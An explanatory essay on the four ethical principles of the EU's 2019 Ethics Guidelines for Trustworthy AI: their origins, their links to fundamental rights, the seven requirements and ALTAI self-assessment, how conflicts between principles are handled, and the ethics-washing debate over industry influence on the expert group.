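# The four ethical principles of the EU Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI

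## Where did the four principles come from, and what does each one ask?

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) contain four ethical principles for people who develop, deploy or use artificial intelligence (AI): respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Explicability means, roughly, that people can find out what an AI system is for and how it works, and can get an explanation of its decisions as far as possible. The Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), asked for the Guidelines and published them. An independent body, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), wrote them and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. The Guidelines are not legally binding.

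### The expert group and its mandate

In April 2018 the Commission published an AI strategy that aimed to raise investment, prepare for social and economic change, and secure an adequate ethical and legal framework. In June it set up the AI HLEG, with 52 members, and asked it to write the Guidelines for practitioners and the Policy and Investment Recommendations for EU institutions and member states. The Recommendations, which followed in June 2019, contain the group's advice on new binding rules.

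Many lists of ethical principles for AI already existed, and Denmark, Finland, Singapore, Japan, Canada and several international bodies were working on their own. Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, explains that this variety was good for debate but gave companies in the single European market little help in knowing which rules to follow. Smuha coordinated the expert group that wrote the Guidelines from within the Commission, and the paper is an insider's account. The group's members came from 28 countries and included academics, company representatives, consumer organisations, other NGOs and trade unions. They had to adopt their documents by consensus if possible, and any member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion. Nobody did, although the first page carries a reservation that members do not necessarily agree with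 every statement. The work took nine months, a deadline that members criticised.

"Trustworthy AI", the central term of the High-Level Expert Group on AI, has three components. The AI must be lawful, ethical, and both technically and socially robust, since a well-meant system can still do damage when it fails. The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), released for consultation on 18 December 2018, had only two components, technical robustness and "ethical purpose". The second covered both obedience to the law and respect for ethical principles. The draft received more than 500 comments, and many commenters complained that it ran law and ethics together, so that a reader might take voluntary ethics for a replacement for legislation. The group appointed a small legal task force to review the text, and Smuha traces the separate "lawful" component to that review. The four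 principles belong to the ethical component, though existing law already contains a good part of what they require.

### From medical ethics to AI

Most of the list comes from medicine. In 1979 the American ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress published *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which proposed four principles for medical practice and research. *Should explainability be a fifth ethical principle in AI ethics?* (Cortese, Cozman and colleagues, 2022) defines respect for autonomy as a norm of respecting and supporting people's own decisions, and nonmaleficence as a norm of not causing harm. It defines beneficence as a group of norms about relieving or preventing harm, providing benefits, and weighing benefits against risks and costs. Justice is a group of norms for distributing benefits, risks and costs fairly. Philosophers call this approach principlism. According to *Defending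 explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* (Adams, 2023), it is attractive because people who disagree about moral theory can often agree on these mid-level norms and go on to decide the case in front of them.

AI4People, a project of the institute Atomium–EISMD, applied the four principles of medical ethics to AI. In *AI4People—An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) counted 47 principles in six recent statements of AI ethics, including the Asilomar principles, the Montreal Declaration and a report by a UK House of Lords committee. The four medical principles fitted this material surprisingly well, but they left out a recurring demand to understand AI systems and to hold someone to account for them. This demand appeared as "transparency", "intelligibility" and "accountability" in different documents. Floridi and colleagues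 combined these into a new principle, explicability, which covers both how a system works (intelligibility) and who is responsible for the way it works (accountability).

Floridi and colleagues kept explicability separate from the medical principles because roles in AI are less clear than in a hospital, where it is usually obvious who is the doctor and who is the patient. A small number of people design AI systems that change everyone else's lives, and the workings are obscure to all but experts, if even to them. Explicability therefore enables the other principles. Without some knowledge of how a system works, nobody can tell whether it does good or harm, decide sensibly what to hand over to it, or establish who should answer for a bad result.

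The expert group also had access to nine principles that the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE), which advises the Commission, had published in March 2018. The EGE based them on the EU Treaties and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, and one of its representatives presented them at the expert group's first meeting. They included human dignity, autonomy, responsibility, sustainability, and a combined principle of justice, equity and solidarity. AI4People had already synthesized the EGE statement with five other documents, and the expert group adopted AI4People's five principles for its draft: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability. It credited AI4People and argued that existing proposals converged, since these five broad headings could cover most of them.

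The final Guidelines have four principles. Non-maleficence became prevention of harm, justice became fairness, and beneficence disappeared from the list. In the draft it had covered a great deal, from "wealth maximization" to a peaceful society, cheap public services and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. In the Guidelines what is left of it, in the passage that introduces the principles, is one sentence to the effect that AI systems should improve individual and collective wellbeing. (Elsewhere, as Cortese and colleagues point out, the group does ask practitioners to maximise the benefits of AI while reducing its risks.)

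It is not clear why beneficence was dropped. Smuha lists its inclusion among the most controversial points the group discussed. She adds that divisions on such points often did not follow the stakeholder groups, so this was probably not simply a dispute between companies and consumer organisations. Smuha reports no member's reasons, and no member seems to have published any. One guess is that a duty to do good fits poorly with a framework based on rights, which mostly protect people from harm. Another is that some members regarded a principle that promised wealth as economic policy.

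The renaming also blurs Beauchamp and Childress's distinction between nonmaleficence, which covers not causing harm, and beneficence, which includes preventing it. A developer who must make sure that outsiders cannot misuse a system has to prevent harm as well as avoid causing it. "Prevention of harm" therefore still includes part of beneficence, even though the group removed that word.

### From rights to principles

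Medical ethics explains where the list came from. The group's justification for it is different: the four principles rest on fundamental rights, meaning the rights in the EU Treaties, the Charter and international human rights law. The group picks out five families of rights as especially relevant to AI:

- respect for human dignity
- freedom of the individual
- respect for democracy, justice and the rule of law
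- equality, non-discrimination and solidarity, including the rights of minorities
- citizens' rights, such as the right to vote, to good administration and to see public documents

The Guidelines treat fundamental rights both as law and as moral claims that every person has by being human. As law, the rights are enforceable in court and fall under the "lawful" component of Trustworthy AI. The moral claims support the "ethical" component and can justify demands that no statute yet makes.

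The draft gives an example of how a right leads to a principle. Human dignity means that people have worth whatever their job, appearance or country, so they should be free to make choices about their own lives. This is the principle of autonomy. To choose freely whether to have anything to do with an AI system, people need enough information about it, which leads to the value of informed consent. The group also cited a precedent, the Oviedo Convention of 1997, a Council of Europe treaty that applies human rights to biology and medicine.

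The reasoning is plausible but falls short of a derivation, as the group partly admitted when it conceded in the draft that values may often come before rights or principles. It also described the relationship between ethics and rights in opposite ways, writing that ethics is the foundation for fundamental rights and, a page later, that fundamental rights are the bedrock for ethical principles.

A footnote in the final Guidelines connects the principles to particular articles of the Charter, but in modest terms, with the principles "linked" to rights or "associated" with them. The table shows these pairings and where each principle came from.

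| Biomedical ethics | Draft, December 2018 | Guidelines, April 2019 | Charter articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for autonomy | Autonomy | Respect for human autonomy | 1 (dignity) and 6 (liberty) |
| Nonmaleficence | Non-maleficence | Prevention of harm | 3 (physical and mental integrity) |
| Justice | Justice | Fairness | 21 and following (non-discrimination, solidarity, justice) |
| No equivalent | Explicability | Explicability | 47 (effective remedy and fair trial) |
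| Beneficence | Beneficence | One sentence on wellbeing | None |

Some of these links are closer than others. A principle against harm follows easily from a right to physical and mental integrity. Article 47 supports an explanation for someone who wants to challenge a decision, but hardly a general demand for openness about what AI systems can do. The link to Article 6 is looser still, because that article mainly protects against arbitrary detention, which is some way from the freedom to make up one's own mind. The pairings could also have been different. The Charter puts informed consent to medical treatment in Article 3, beside bodily integrity, while the draft used informed consent to illustrate autonomy. Article 8 protects personal data, but none of the four principles is devoted to it. "Association" is therefore the better word, because the rights give good reasons for each principle,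 but someone who started from the Charter alone could have arrived at a different set.

### What each principle requires

Respect for human autonomy means that people who interact with AI keep full control over their own lives and can take part in democracy. Under the Guidelines, AI systems should not unjustifiably coerce, deceive, manipulate or herd people. The way tasks are divided between people and machines should leave meaningful room for human choice, which requires human oversight. At work, AI should support people and help create meaningful jobs.

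The principle gives no test for when steering people's behaviour becomes "unjustifiable". Most people would allow an app that nags its owner to take a medicine, even though it steers behaviour, but other kinds of steering should be unacceptable to everyone. A suggestion from Floridi and colleagues helps a little. They favour nudges that people choose for themselves and, more generally, a "decide-to-delegate" model, in which a person may hand a decision to a machine as long as they chose to do so and can take it back, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot. The draft was more concrete than the final text, listing rights to decide whether to be subject to AI decision-making, to know that one is dealing with AI, to opt out and to withdraw. The final statement of the principle omits this list, although a duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system appears among the seven requirements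 that the group built on the principles.

Prevention of harm covers harm to people's bodies, minds and dignity, and less tangible harm to social, cultural and political life. Examples in the draft included financial loss and ideological polarisation. Systems must be safe, technically robust and protected against malicious use. The principle also covers the natural environment and other living beings. In the draft, the group listed environmental concerns such as the electricity for computing, the data warehouses, and the minerals for batteries, which often come from uncertified mines where people work in inhumane conditions. Vulnerable people, such as children or persons with disabilities, should get more attention and take part in developing the systems.

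The group singles out situations in which one side has much more power or information than the other, as between employers and employees, businesses and consumers, or governments and citizens. These imbalances matter because the same tool can be harmless in one relationship and oppressive in another. Software that measures typing speed may be harmless fun for a hobbyist but oppressive for a clerk whose manager reads the figures. Floridi and colleagues had noticed that older documents left it unclear whether the duty to do no harm fell on the people who make AI or on the AI itself. They answered that it can apply to both, since the aim is to prevent harm, whether it comes from human intent or from unpredicted behaviour by a machine.

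Fairness in the Guidelines has a substantive and a procedural side. The substantive side requires a just distribution of benefits and costs, freedom from unfair bias, discrimination and stigma, and equal opportunity in access to education, goods, services and technology. It also requires means to be proportionate to ends. The procedural side requires that people be able to contest a decision and obtain redress, for which they need to know who is accountable and how the decision was made. A bank whose loan model treats all groups of applicants equally well would still fall short if a rejected applicant had nobody to complain to, and an excellent complaints process would not make up for a biased model. The Guidelines do not choose between competing measures of bias, and they acknowledge that people understand fairness in many ways.

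Under the principle of explicability, processes should be transparent, organisations should be open about what a system can do and what it is for, and decisions should be explainable, as far as possible, to the people they affect directly or indirectly. The words "as far as possible" allow for "black box" systems, whose makers cannot always say why a model produced a particular output or which inputs counted. For these systems, the group says that practitioners may instead have to ensure traceability, auditability and clear communication about capabilities, provided that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights. How much explanation a system needs depends on the context and on how bad the consequences of a wrong output would be. The draft illustrates this by comparing a system that recommends songs with one that recommends a critical medical treatment.

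Cortese and colleagues find this passage unclear in two places. It doesn't specify how transparency relates to explicability, and it promises explanations to everyone although most existing techniques produce results that only data scientists can use. For example, a tool that highlights which parts of an image influenced a neural network's output may be very helpful to an engineer but of little use to a patient.

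### Is explicability a principle at all?

Philosophers have mostly accepted autonomy, harm and fairness as headings for AI ethics, but explicability has drawn more criticism. In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Robbins (2019) argues that explicability principles, including those from Microsoft, Google and the EU draft, wrongly attach the demand for explanation to the decision-maker instead of the decision. We ask people to explain decisions that could do serious harm, such as a bank's refusal of a loan, but not every decision they make. On this view, we should first settle which decisions need an explanation and then keep opaque machine learning out of them, while its harmless uses need no explanation.

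The final Guidelines partly address this objection by demanding more when the stakes are higher. In response to Robbins, Cortese and colleagues reasonably ask how anyone can know in advance which uses are low-risk.

The "catch" in Robbins's title is the bolder argument that requiring explicability would make the AI redundant. An explanation helps only if we already know which considerations are acceptable for the decision. But if we know that, we can write them into an ordinary program and do not need machine learning.

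This looks too quick, because people can recognise a bad reason without being able to list all the good ones. A case that Adams uses for another purpose shows this. A hospital has a model that predicts which pneumonia patients are likely to die, so that doctors can decide whom to admit. The model has learned that patients with asthma are at lower risk, but they died less often in the training data only because they had gone straight to intensive care. A doctor who relied on the model would send home some of the people in most danger. If the doctor can see that the model treats asthma as lowering the risk, she can reject it without having a complete rule for who survives pneumonia.

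A more conceptual objection is that explanations matter but don't need a principle of their own. For Cortese and colleagues, explainability either provides knowledge we need to apply the real principles or is a demand that follows from them. If it always appears alongside autonomy, harm or justice, then it depends on them. Ursin, Timmermann and Steger (2022), in *Explicability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, reached a similar position from the documents of radiologists' associations. In medicine, the duty to avoid harm already gives doctors and developers reason to keep systems open to human checking, informed consent already requires an honest conversation with the patient, and justice already requires a chance to appeal.

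Adams replies that the critics expect too much of a principle. In the original form of principlism, a principle was justified by mediating between abstract theory and practical decisions, and explicability does that. Under any plausible moral theory, professionals must understand their tools if they are to answer for the results. Explicability would also not be the first supporting principle of this kind. The ethicist Joseph DeMarco had proposed a "mutuality principle" for medicine, which obliges people to prevent conflicts between the other four. Adams accepts that explicability ranks below the other principles and sees no harm in that.

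This succeeds as a defence of the word "principle", but it is less successful at showing that explicability forbids anything the other principles permit. Such a case would settle whether explicability is a principle in its own right or only a means. One possible example is a system that is safe, accurate and fair, that people use by free choice, and that nobody can explain. That system lacks something only if explicability matters in its own right.

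The Guidelines tend to support the first answer. Procedural fairness already requires decisions to be explicable, so part of explicability appears twice. The group justifies the principle by saying that it builds trust and that people cannot properly contest a decision without information. The Guidelines also allow black-box systems to stay in use if other safeguards are in place and fundamental rights are protected, which treats explicability as a means. The practical reason for giving it a separate heading is that designers might otherwise forget about it.

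Researchers have not settled the question since. Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt (2024), in *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, reviewed the published reasons for and against requiring explainability in medical decision support and found no clear agreement. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, returns to the reasons for requiring it. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, start from the opacity of systems in criminal justice, health care and finance. One popular remedy there is a second algorithm that approximates the opaque system and explains the approximation. Babic and colleagues note that critics call these explanations after-the-fact rationalisations. Cortese and colleagues similarly worry that developers under pressure to explain might build systems whose explanations satisfy users but have little to do with how the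 decision was made.

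## How do the principles become seven requirements, and what happens when they conflict?

A developer told to respect human autonomy can do little until someone explains what that involves. The Guidelines therefore have three levels: the four principles, seven requirements for AI systems, and an assessment list of questions that organisations can ask about their own systems. According to Smuha, the group went beyond principles because it worried that signing up to voluntary ethics could become an empty PR exercise.

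### From ten requirements to seven

| Requirement | What it covers | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Fundamental rights, informed decisions, human oversight | Respect for human autonomy |
| Technical robustness and safety | Resistance to attack, a fallback plan, accuracy, reliability, reproducibility | Prevention of harm |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy, quality and integrity of data, access to data | Prevention of harm |
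| Transparency | Traceability, explanations, openness about capabilities and limits | Explicability |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Avoiding unfair bias, accessibility, participation of stakeholders | Fairness |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Sustainability, social impact, democracy | Fairness and prevention of harm |
| Accountability | Audits, reporting of negative impacts, trade-offs, redress | Fairness |

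The High-Level Expert Group on AI listed ten requirements alphabetically in its draft to stress that they were equally important. It then shortened the list to seven, mostly by merging human oversight with autonomy, robustness with safety, privacy with data governance, and "design for all" with non-discrimination. The only addition was societal and environmental well-being. The European Commission's summary of this requirement opens with the demand that AI systems benefit all human beings, including future generations. This is very close to beneficence, which the group had just removed from the principles, so the duty to do good now appears among the requirements.

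The group calls the final list non-exhaustive. It asserts the links in the right-hand column without arguing for them, usually by saying that a requirement is "closely linked" to a principle. Some of the links could easily have been different. The group puts privacy under prevention of harm, but an employer who secretly reads a worker's messages takes away some of the worker's control over her life even if nothing bad follows, which seems closer to a matter of autonomy. The group puts accountability under fairness, although AI4People had made it half of explicability.

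These overlaps make the requirements harder to apply in practice. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) describes a training course built on the seven requirements. In early sessions, participants had difficulty matching the ethical problems they had found to a requirement. Behavioural profiling at work, for example, could go under privacy, fairness, transparency or human agency, and Prégent and Grinbaum accept that the choice depends partly on who is judging. This matters little in a discussion, but it is awkward for any tool that scores each requirement separately.

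### From autonomy to a stop button

Autonomy shows how the three levels fit together. The principle requires human oversight, and the Guidelines describe three forms of it:

- **Human in the loop:** a person can intervene in every decision the system makes.
- **Human on the loop:** people can intervene during the design of the system and monitor it in operation.
- **Human in command:** people oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decide when and how to use it, or whether to use it at all.

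A bank that uses AI to block suspicious payments could oversee it in three ways. With a human in the loop, an employee confirms each block. With a human on the loop, staff set the thresholds and watch the error rate. With a human in command, managers can decide not to use the system for certain payments. The group concedes that intervention in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable, which is probably true for a bank that processes thousands of payments a minute. Where people can exercise less oversight, the group asks for more testing and stricter governance.

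Researchers use slightly different terms. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes human in command simply as people determining the AI's high-level functioning, and adds human out of the loop for systems that run without direct human input. It also discusses "meaningful human control", a concept for studying how much influence people should have over an action and how aware of it they need to be. The Guidelines' definitions are weaker here because they mostly concern the ability to intervene. An employee who approves 400 recommendations an hour can intervene but may still have very little influence.

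The bottom level is an assessment list of questions, published in a pilot version with the Guidelines in 2019. In it, the group asked organisations who the "human in control" was, when that person could intervene, and how they would detect that something had gone wrong. The group also asked whether they had a stop button or another way to abort an operation safely and, if so, whether it stopped the whole process, stopped part of it, or handed control to a human.

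An engineer can answer these questions, which makes them more useful than "respect autonomy". But a stop button gives control to the operator, while the principle is meant to protect everyone who deals with the system. Other questions in the list come closer to that aim, such as whether chatbot users know they are talking to a machine.

### The pilot and the final assessment list

The group tested the list between 26 June and 1 December 2019. Over 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). They could answer an online survey or send comments and examples of good practice through the European AI Alliance, the Commission's discussion forum. The group also held fifty in-depth interviews with selected companies, according to DataEthics.eu's *New assessment list for trustworthy AI*.

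In *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, on the finished tool's website, the High-Level Expert Group on AI sorts the feedback under feasibility, content, structure and relation to existing rules. In response, it shortened the list, removed overlapping questions, let users skip questions that did not apply, and separated legal obligations from recommendations. It presented the result, known as ALTAI, on 17 July 2020.

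ALTAI is a voluntary self-assessment. Its web version produces a chart of scores for the seven requirements and a list of recommendations. In *How to complete ALTAI*, the High-Level Expert Group on AI says it does not guarantee that a system assessed this way meets the requirements.

That caution seems justified. In *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI*, Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud (2026) applied the list to a product recommender that a Norwegian marketplace for used goods had bought from a supplier. The three researchers each completed an assessment, after a joint trial run to agree on how to read the questions, and two senior employees of the company completed a fourth together. The results varied widely. For transparency, one researcher's score was zero, the other two researchers' scores were about 3, and the company's was about 4, although its staff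 could not answer several questions about how the component worked inside. The main point of agreement was a low score for technical robustness.

Tokas and colleagues conclude that the charts are useful for starting a discussion but do not measure trustworthiness objectively. The company found the exercise "very little useful" for evaluating the recommender, because the questions seemed to be written for firms that develop their own algorithms. One of the tool's standard recommendations was to install a stop button, which makes sense for an autonomous machine but is hard to interpret for an online shop. This is only one product, and a system built in-house would probably have involved less guesswork, but many organisations now buy their AI from someone else.

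Developers can also pursue a high score with little effort. *Trustworthy Data-driven Chronological Age Estimation from Panoramic Dental Images* (2026) describes the developers' self-assessment of a program that estimates people's age from dental X-rays. Their lowest score, 3.66, was for human agency and oversight. In response, they added a disclaimer to the software affirming their respect for human autonomy, but the disclaimer gives nobody a new way to question or override an estimate.

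*E-LENS* (2025) also cites a review which found that ALTAI lacked actionable recommendations, particularly for industry. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) concludes from interviews with companies that people widely accept the Guidelines' principles in theory but find them difficult to implement. Tokas and colleagues also complain that ALTAI gives little help in deciding between requirements when they conflict, a problem that matters more for ethics than for usability.

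### What the Guidelines say about conflicts

Conflicts are common. Openness about how a system works can help people misuse it. Checking whether a system discriminates may require sensitive personal data, which can conflict with privacy. The AI Act later included a rule on this. Prégent and Grinbaum note that audit logs improve accountability but create privacy risks. In its draft, the group wrote that there was "no set way" to deal with trade-offs, and advised people to return to the underlying rights and consult an ethics expert.

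The final Guidelines state that tensions between the principles have "no fixed solution" and call for "accountable deliberation", in keeping with the EU's commitment to democratic participation and due process. Practitioners should reason from evidence rather than rely on intuition or choose at random. Whatever they decide, the overall benefits of an AI system should substantially exceed the foreseeable risks to individuals. Some fundamental rights, such as human dignity, are absolute, so nobody may balance them against anything else.

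The group's example is predictive policing, the use of AI to forecast crime. It may reduce crime, which serves the prevention of harm, but it can involve surveillance that intrudes on people's liberty and privacy. Neither limit settles this case. The benefits to a whole city might substantially exceed the risks to individuals even if those risks fell on the residents of two or three districts. Liberty and privacy are not absolute rights in European law, so a police force may weigh them against public safety. (The AI Act now has its own rules on predictive policing.)

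It is also unclear how much is absolute. The group writes that certain rights "and correlated principles" are absolute, and it associates autonomy with both dignity and liberty, which suggests that part of autonomy cannot be balanced against other principles. Yet autonomy is one of the two principles to be balanced in the policing example, and the group doesn't explain which parts of it are absolute.

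The practical procedure appears further on, under accountability. In outline, an organisation should:

1. Identify the interests and values that the system affects.
2. Where they conflict, openly acknowledge the trade-off and evaluate the risk to ethical principles, including fundamental rights.
3. If no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, not go ahead with the system in that form.
4. Otherwise make a reasoned decision and document it.
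5. Answer for the way it made the decision, keep reviewing it, and change the system where necessary.

Step 3 is the closest the Guidelines come to a prohibition, because the group had dropped "red lines" for uses of AI that no benefit could justify. Its wording, "in that form", allows developers to redesign the system and try again.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a hospital wants to screen 10,000 people for a disease that 100 of them have. An opaque model finds 90 of the cases and an explainable model finds 80, with the same number of false alarms. The hospital cannot find out why the opaque model gave a particular result, but it can log the results and check the error rates.

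The people who are ill benefit from a model that detects their illness. Everyone who takes part may want to know why the model flagged or cleared them, and doctors need a way to catch its mistakes. In the Guidelines' terms, accuracy (part of technical robustness) conflicts with transparency.

The hospital should first check that the conflict is real. Petersen (2021), in *Ethical guidelines for the use of artificial intelligence and value conflict challenges*, distinguishes genuine conflicts from superficial ones, which disappear once people specify what each value requires. Patients may only want to know what the model is for, how often it is wrong and what tests come next, and the hospital can tell them this about the opaque model too. Let us assume that patients and doctors want reasons for individual results, which makes the conflict genuine.

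The opaque model misses 10 cases and the explainable one misses 20, so choosing the explainable model means that ten more people do not get an early diagnosis. The harm from opacity is harder to estimate, because doctors may fail to notice that the model has learned something false. The totals can also hide who benefits. Suppose half of the 100 patients are women, and the opaque model finds all 50 men and 40 of the women, while the explainable model finds 40 of each. An audit would reveal this difference without explaining any individual result. The explainable model is more equal only because it finds fewer of the men, and it finds no more of the women.

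Either choice appears acceptable. The principle of explicability allows black-box systems where other safeguards are in place, and nothing in the Guidelines requires a hospital to use the most accurate model available. But if the supplier refused to let the hospital log or test the opaque model, the hospital should not use the model in that form, because it would have neither explanations nor the safeguards meant to replace them.

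Whichever model it picks, the hospital has to write down its reasons and review them later. If a new explainable model finds 88 cases next year, the opaque model's advantage shrinks from ten patients to two, and the old reasons may no longer be good enough.

Under this procedure, the hospital may not choose by default, ignore the patients its chosen model will miss, or buy a system it cannot check. But the procedure does not determine whether ten early diagnoses are worth more than the explanations. Most people would probably prefer the explainable model if it found 89 cases but not if it found 50, and the Guidelines contain no method for finding the threshold in between. The rule about benefits and risks does not settle the choice either, since both models may pass it easily, so two hospitals could follow every step and both comply while choosing different models.

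### Can principles guide action without a ranking?

Critics say that result shows the principles don't do what they are meant to do. Petersen discusses a similar case, in which an algorithm predicts reoffending more accurately than judges can without it, but its maker keeps the inputs secret. Guidelines that require both accuracy and transparency don't settle whether the judge should use it. Petersen found no detailed ranking of such values by any scholar or organisation, only a hint in a Commission document that describes AI as a means to human flourishing, progress and innovation. Petersen thinks this suggests that these three goals could override transparency or privacy.

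That reading seems strained, because the sentence is about what AI is for. The passage on absolute rights is better evidence of a ranking, because it puts some rights above everything else. The Guidelines' ranking has only two levels, though, and most of the difficult conflicts, including the hospital's, arise within the lower one.

The usual reply, that ethics depends on context and a complete ranking would lead to bad decisions, is convincing. If prevention of harm always came before explicability, the hospital would have to give up all explanations to find one more case in a million. The reverse ranking would require it to accept any number of missed cases to keep its explanations.

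Petersen thinks we should accept that some conflicts have no single right answer, as Beauchamp and Childress do in medical ethics, and leave the choice to democratic deliberation that includes the people affected. Petersen grants that value monism, the view that only one thing, such as well-being, ultimately matters, resolves every conflict in theory. In practice, people who agree on well-being still disagree about what it is and whether a secret algorithm promotes it. Petersen also suggests that tossing a coin may sometimes be fine when both options are morally right. The expert group would not allow that, since it requires reasons for every trade-off.

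Brent Mittelstadt's 2019 criticism is harder to answer. Prégent and Grinbaum cite Mittelstadt for the point that ethical judgement cannot be reduced to a fixed set of questions, because the meaning of a requirement depends on context. On its own, this counts against a fixed ranking as much as against a checklist. But Mittelstadt also argued that principles work in medicine because medicine has a shared aim in the patient's health, a long professional history, tested ways of putting principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability. AI development has much less of this. Without a ranking, a doctor can still draw on decades of similar cases, but a company with a new product often has none to draw on.

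Training could supply part of what is missing. In Prégent and Grinbaum's course, groups look for measures that serve several requirements at once, justify the trade-offs that remain, and compare their reasoning with other groups'. People who did this regularly might build up a set of cases to draw on when requirements conflict.

The procedure of "accountable deliberation" leaves the decision to the organisation that builds or uses the system. That organisation has to document its reasons, but it does not have to publish them or get the agreement of the people affected. A police force that wanted to use predictive policing, for example, would itself decide how much weight to give residents' privacy.

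## Were the Guidelines ethics-washing?

Ethics-washing means using voluntary ethical commitments to avoid, delay or replace binding rules. The term is older than the Guidelines and appears in the subtitle of *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (Wagner, 2018). Some commenters on the expert group's draft thought the draft came close to ethics-washing. Within a day of the final text's publication, Metzinger, a member of the group, made the accusation publicly in *Ethics washing made in Europe*, an article for the German newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. He called the Guidelines a compromise "of which I am not proud", but also the best text on the subject in the world.

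The accusation combines three claims: that industry shaped the text, that the text lacks substance, and that the exercise served to delay law. Any of them could be true without the others. For example, a committee full of lobbyists could still produce strict guidelines, and the process could delay law for years even if the committee were independent of industry and intended no delay.

### Who was in the group

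*No red lines*, a report by Klöver and Fanta that AlgorithmWatch published in English, counted 23 company employees among the 52 experts, from firms such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. Including trade associations, it counted 26, half the group. It counted only four experts in ethics but did not list them, and that number depends on who qualifies as an ethicist.

EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) also found 26 business representatives, but out of 56 members. Breton (2022), answering a European Parliament question for the Commission, put the number at 23 of the 50 final members. The Commission had used a reserve list to replace members who left, so EUobserver's higher total probably includes people who served at different times.

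| Count | Members | Business | Academia | Civil society and public bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klöver and Fanta | 52 | 26, or 23 without trade associations | Not given | 10 consumer and civil rights organisations |
| EUobserver | 56 | 26 | 21 | 9 |
| Breton | 50 | 23 | 17 | 10 |

On any of these counts, business had between 44% and 50% of the seats, making it the largest bloc but not a majority. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC in the group, told Klöver and Fanta that the software company SAP in effect had three seats, through its own AI expert, the trade association Digitaleurope, and the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. The group had no academic specialist in data protection. According to internal documents that EUobserver obtained, the Commission had originally planned for more civil society experts and fewer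 companies.

EUobserver also found that at least nine of the academics and civil society representatives belonged to institutions funded by large technology companies. Luciano Floridi, the philosopher who led AI4People, ran a laboratory at Oxford that Google and Microsoft helped fund. He replied that funders had no influence on his research or advice. Funding is weak evidence of what anyone argued in a meeting. It may affect who is available to appoint, however, because academics critical of technology companies are less likely to apply for posts those companies pay for.

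### How the red lines disappeared

The better evidence of industry influence concerns the red lines the group dropped. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were responsible for defining them. They held several workshops and proposed to rule out research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring as practised in China, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that hide that they are AI. Industry members then pressed the group to delete the term "red lines" from the whole document. Pachl gave the same account and named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of Digitaleurope, as the person who made sure the term was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

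Three years later, Metzinger told EUobserver that Ala-Pietilä, a former Nokia executive, had told him to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses, and that industry representatives had threatened to leave the group if the word stayed.

Both witnesses had an interest in the outcome, since Metzinger had lost the argument and Pachl's organisation wanted binding law. But they came from different parts of the group. Bonefeld-Dahl did not answer EUobserver's questions, and her statement on the day of publication, in Digitaleurope's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), praised a "very diverse" group that had worked hard to find consensus, without mentioning red lines.

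Companies did not win every argument. Members told EUobserver that Google's representative once proposed copying part of Google's ethics guidelines into the group's text, and that the others refused. One of the two people who drew up the red lines worked for a company.

Smuha, the group's coordinator, argues that industry did not control the group, because decisions required consensus, so no set of stakeholders could impose its views on the others, and because there were no dissenting opinions. But a consensus rule also makes a threat to walk out more effective. If Metzinger's account is accurate, business got the red lines removed without having to outvote anyone. The lack of dissenting opinions doesn't show that members were content either, because Metzinger signed the Guidelines and attacked them in a newspaper almost immediately.

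### What changed between the draft and the final text

The draft that the High-Level Expert Group on AI published in December 2018 already used the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI" for the relevant section. The heading therefore predates the consultation, and comparing the two published versions shows what changed afterwards but not who chose the heading.

| Subject | Draft, December 2018 | Guidelines, April 2019 |
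|---|---|---|
| Position in the document | In the first chapter, straight after the principles | In the last section, beside examples of AI's benefits |
| Automatic identification | Where law or core values do not clearly justify it, assume that people have not consented | Existing law must clearly justify it |
| Covert AI | People must always know whether they are dealing with a machine | Much the same |
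| Citizen scoring | Governments should "never" score citizens systematically | No "never"; scoring needs a clear justification and must be proportionate and fair |
| Autonomous weapons | Serious concern, with a remark that they can reduce collateral damage | Serious concern, without that remark |
| Long-term risks | Three examples in the main text | A general warning, with the examples in a footnote |

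Most, but not all, of these changes weakened the text. The remark about collateral damage had favoured autonomous weapons, so removing it made the passage more critical. The word "never" was the nearest thing to a red line in the draft, and its removal looks like the clearest retreat. However, the group had contradicted it a few pages later, where it objected to mass scoring "especially" when this violated fundamental rights or had no legitimate purpose, and asked for transparency and, ideally, a way to opt out. A government could have found support for a carefully designed scoring system in the draft too.

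The group still treats human dignity as absolute and tells practitioners not to proceed with a system in its current form if it allows no acceptable trade-off, so Metzinger went too far when he told Klöver and Fanta that the final document no longer contained any non-negotiable ethical principles. But a list of forbidden uses would have been easier to enforce. If a city council wanted to identify everyone in a public square, it could not dispute that it was using facial recognition, though it could argue for months about whether this violated human dignity.

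### Long-term risks

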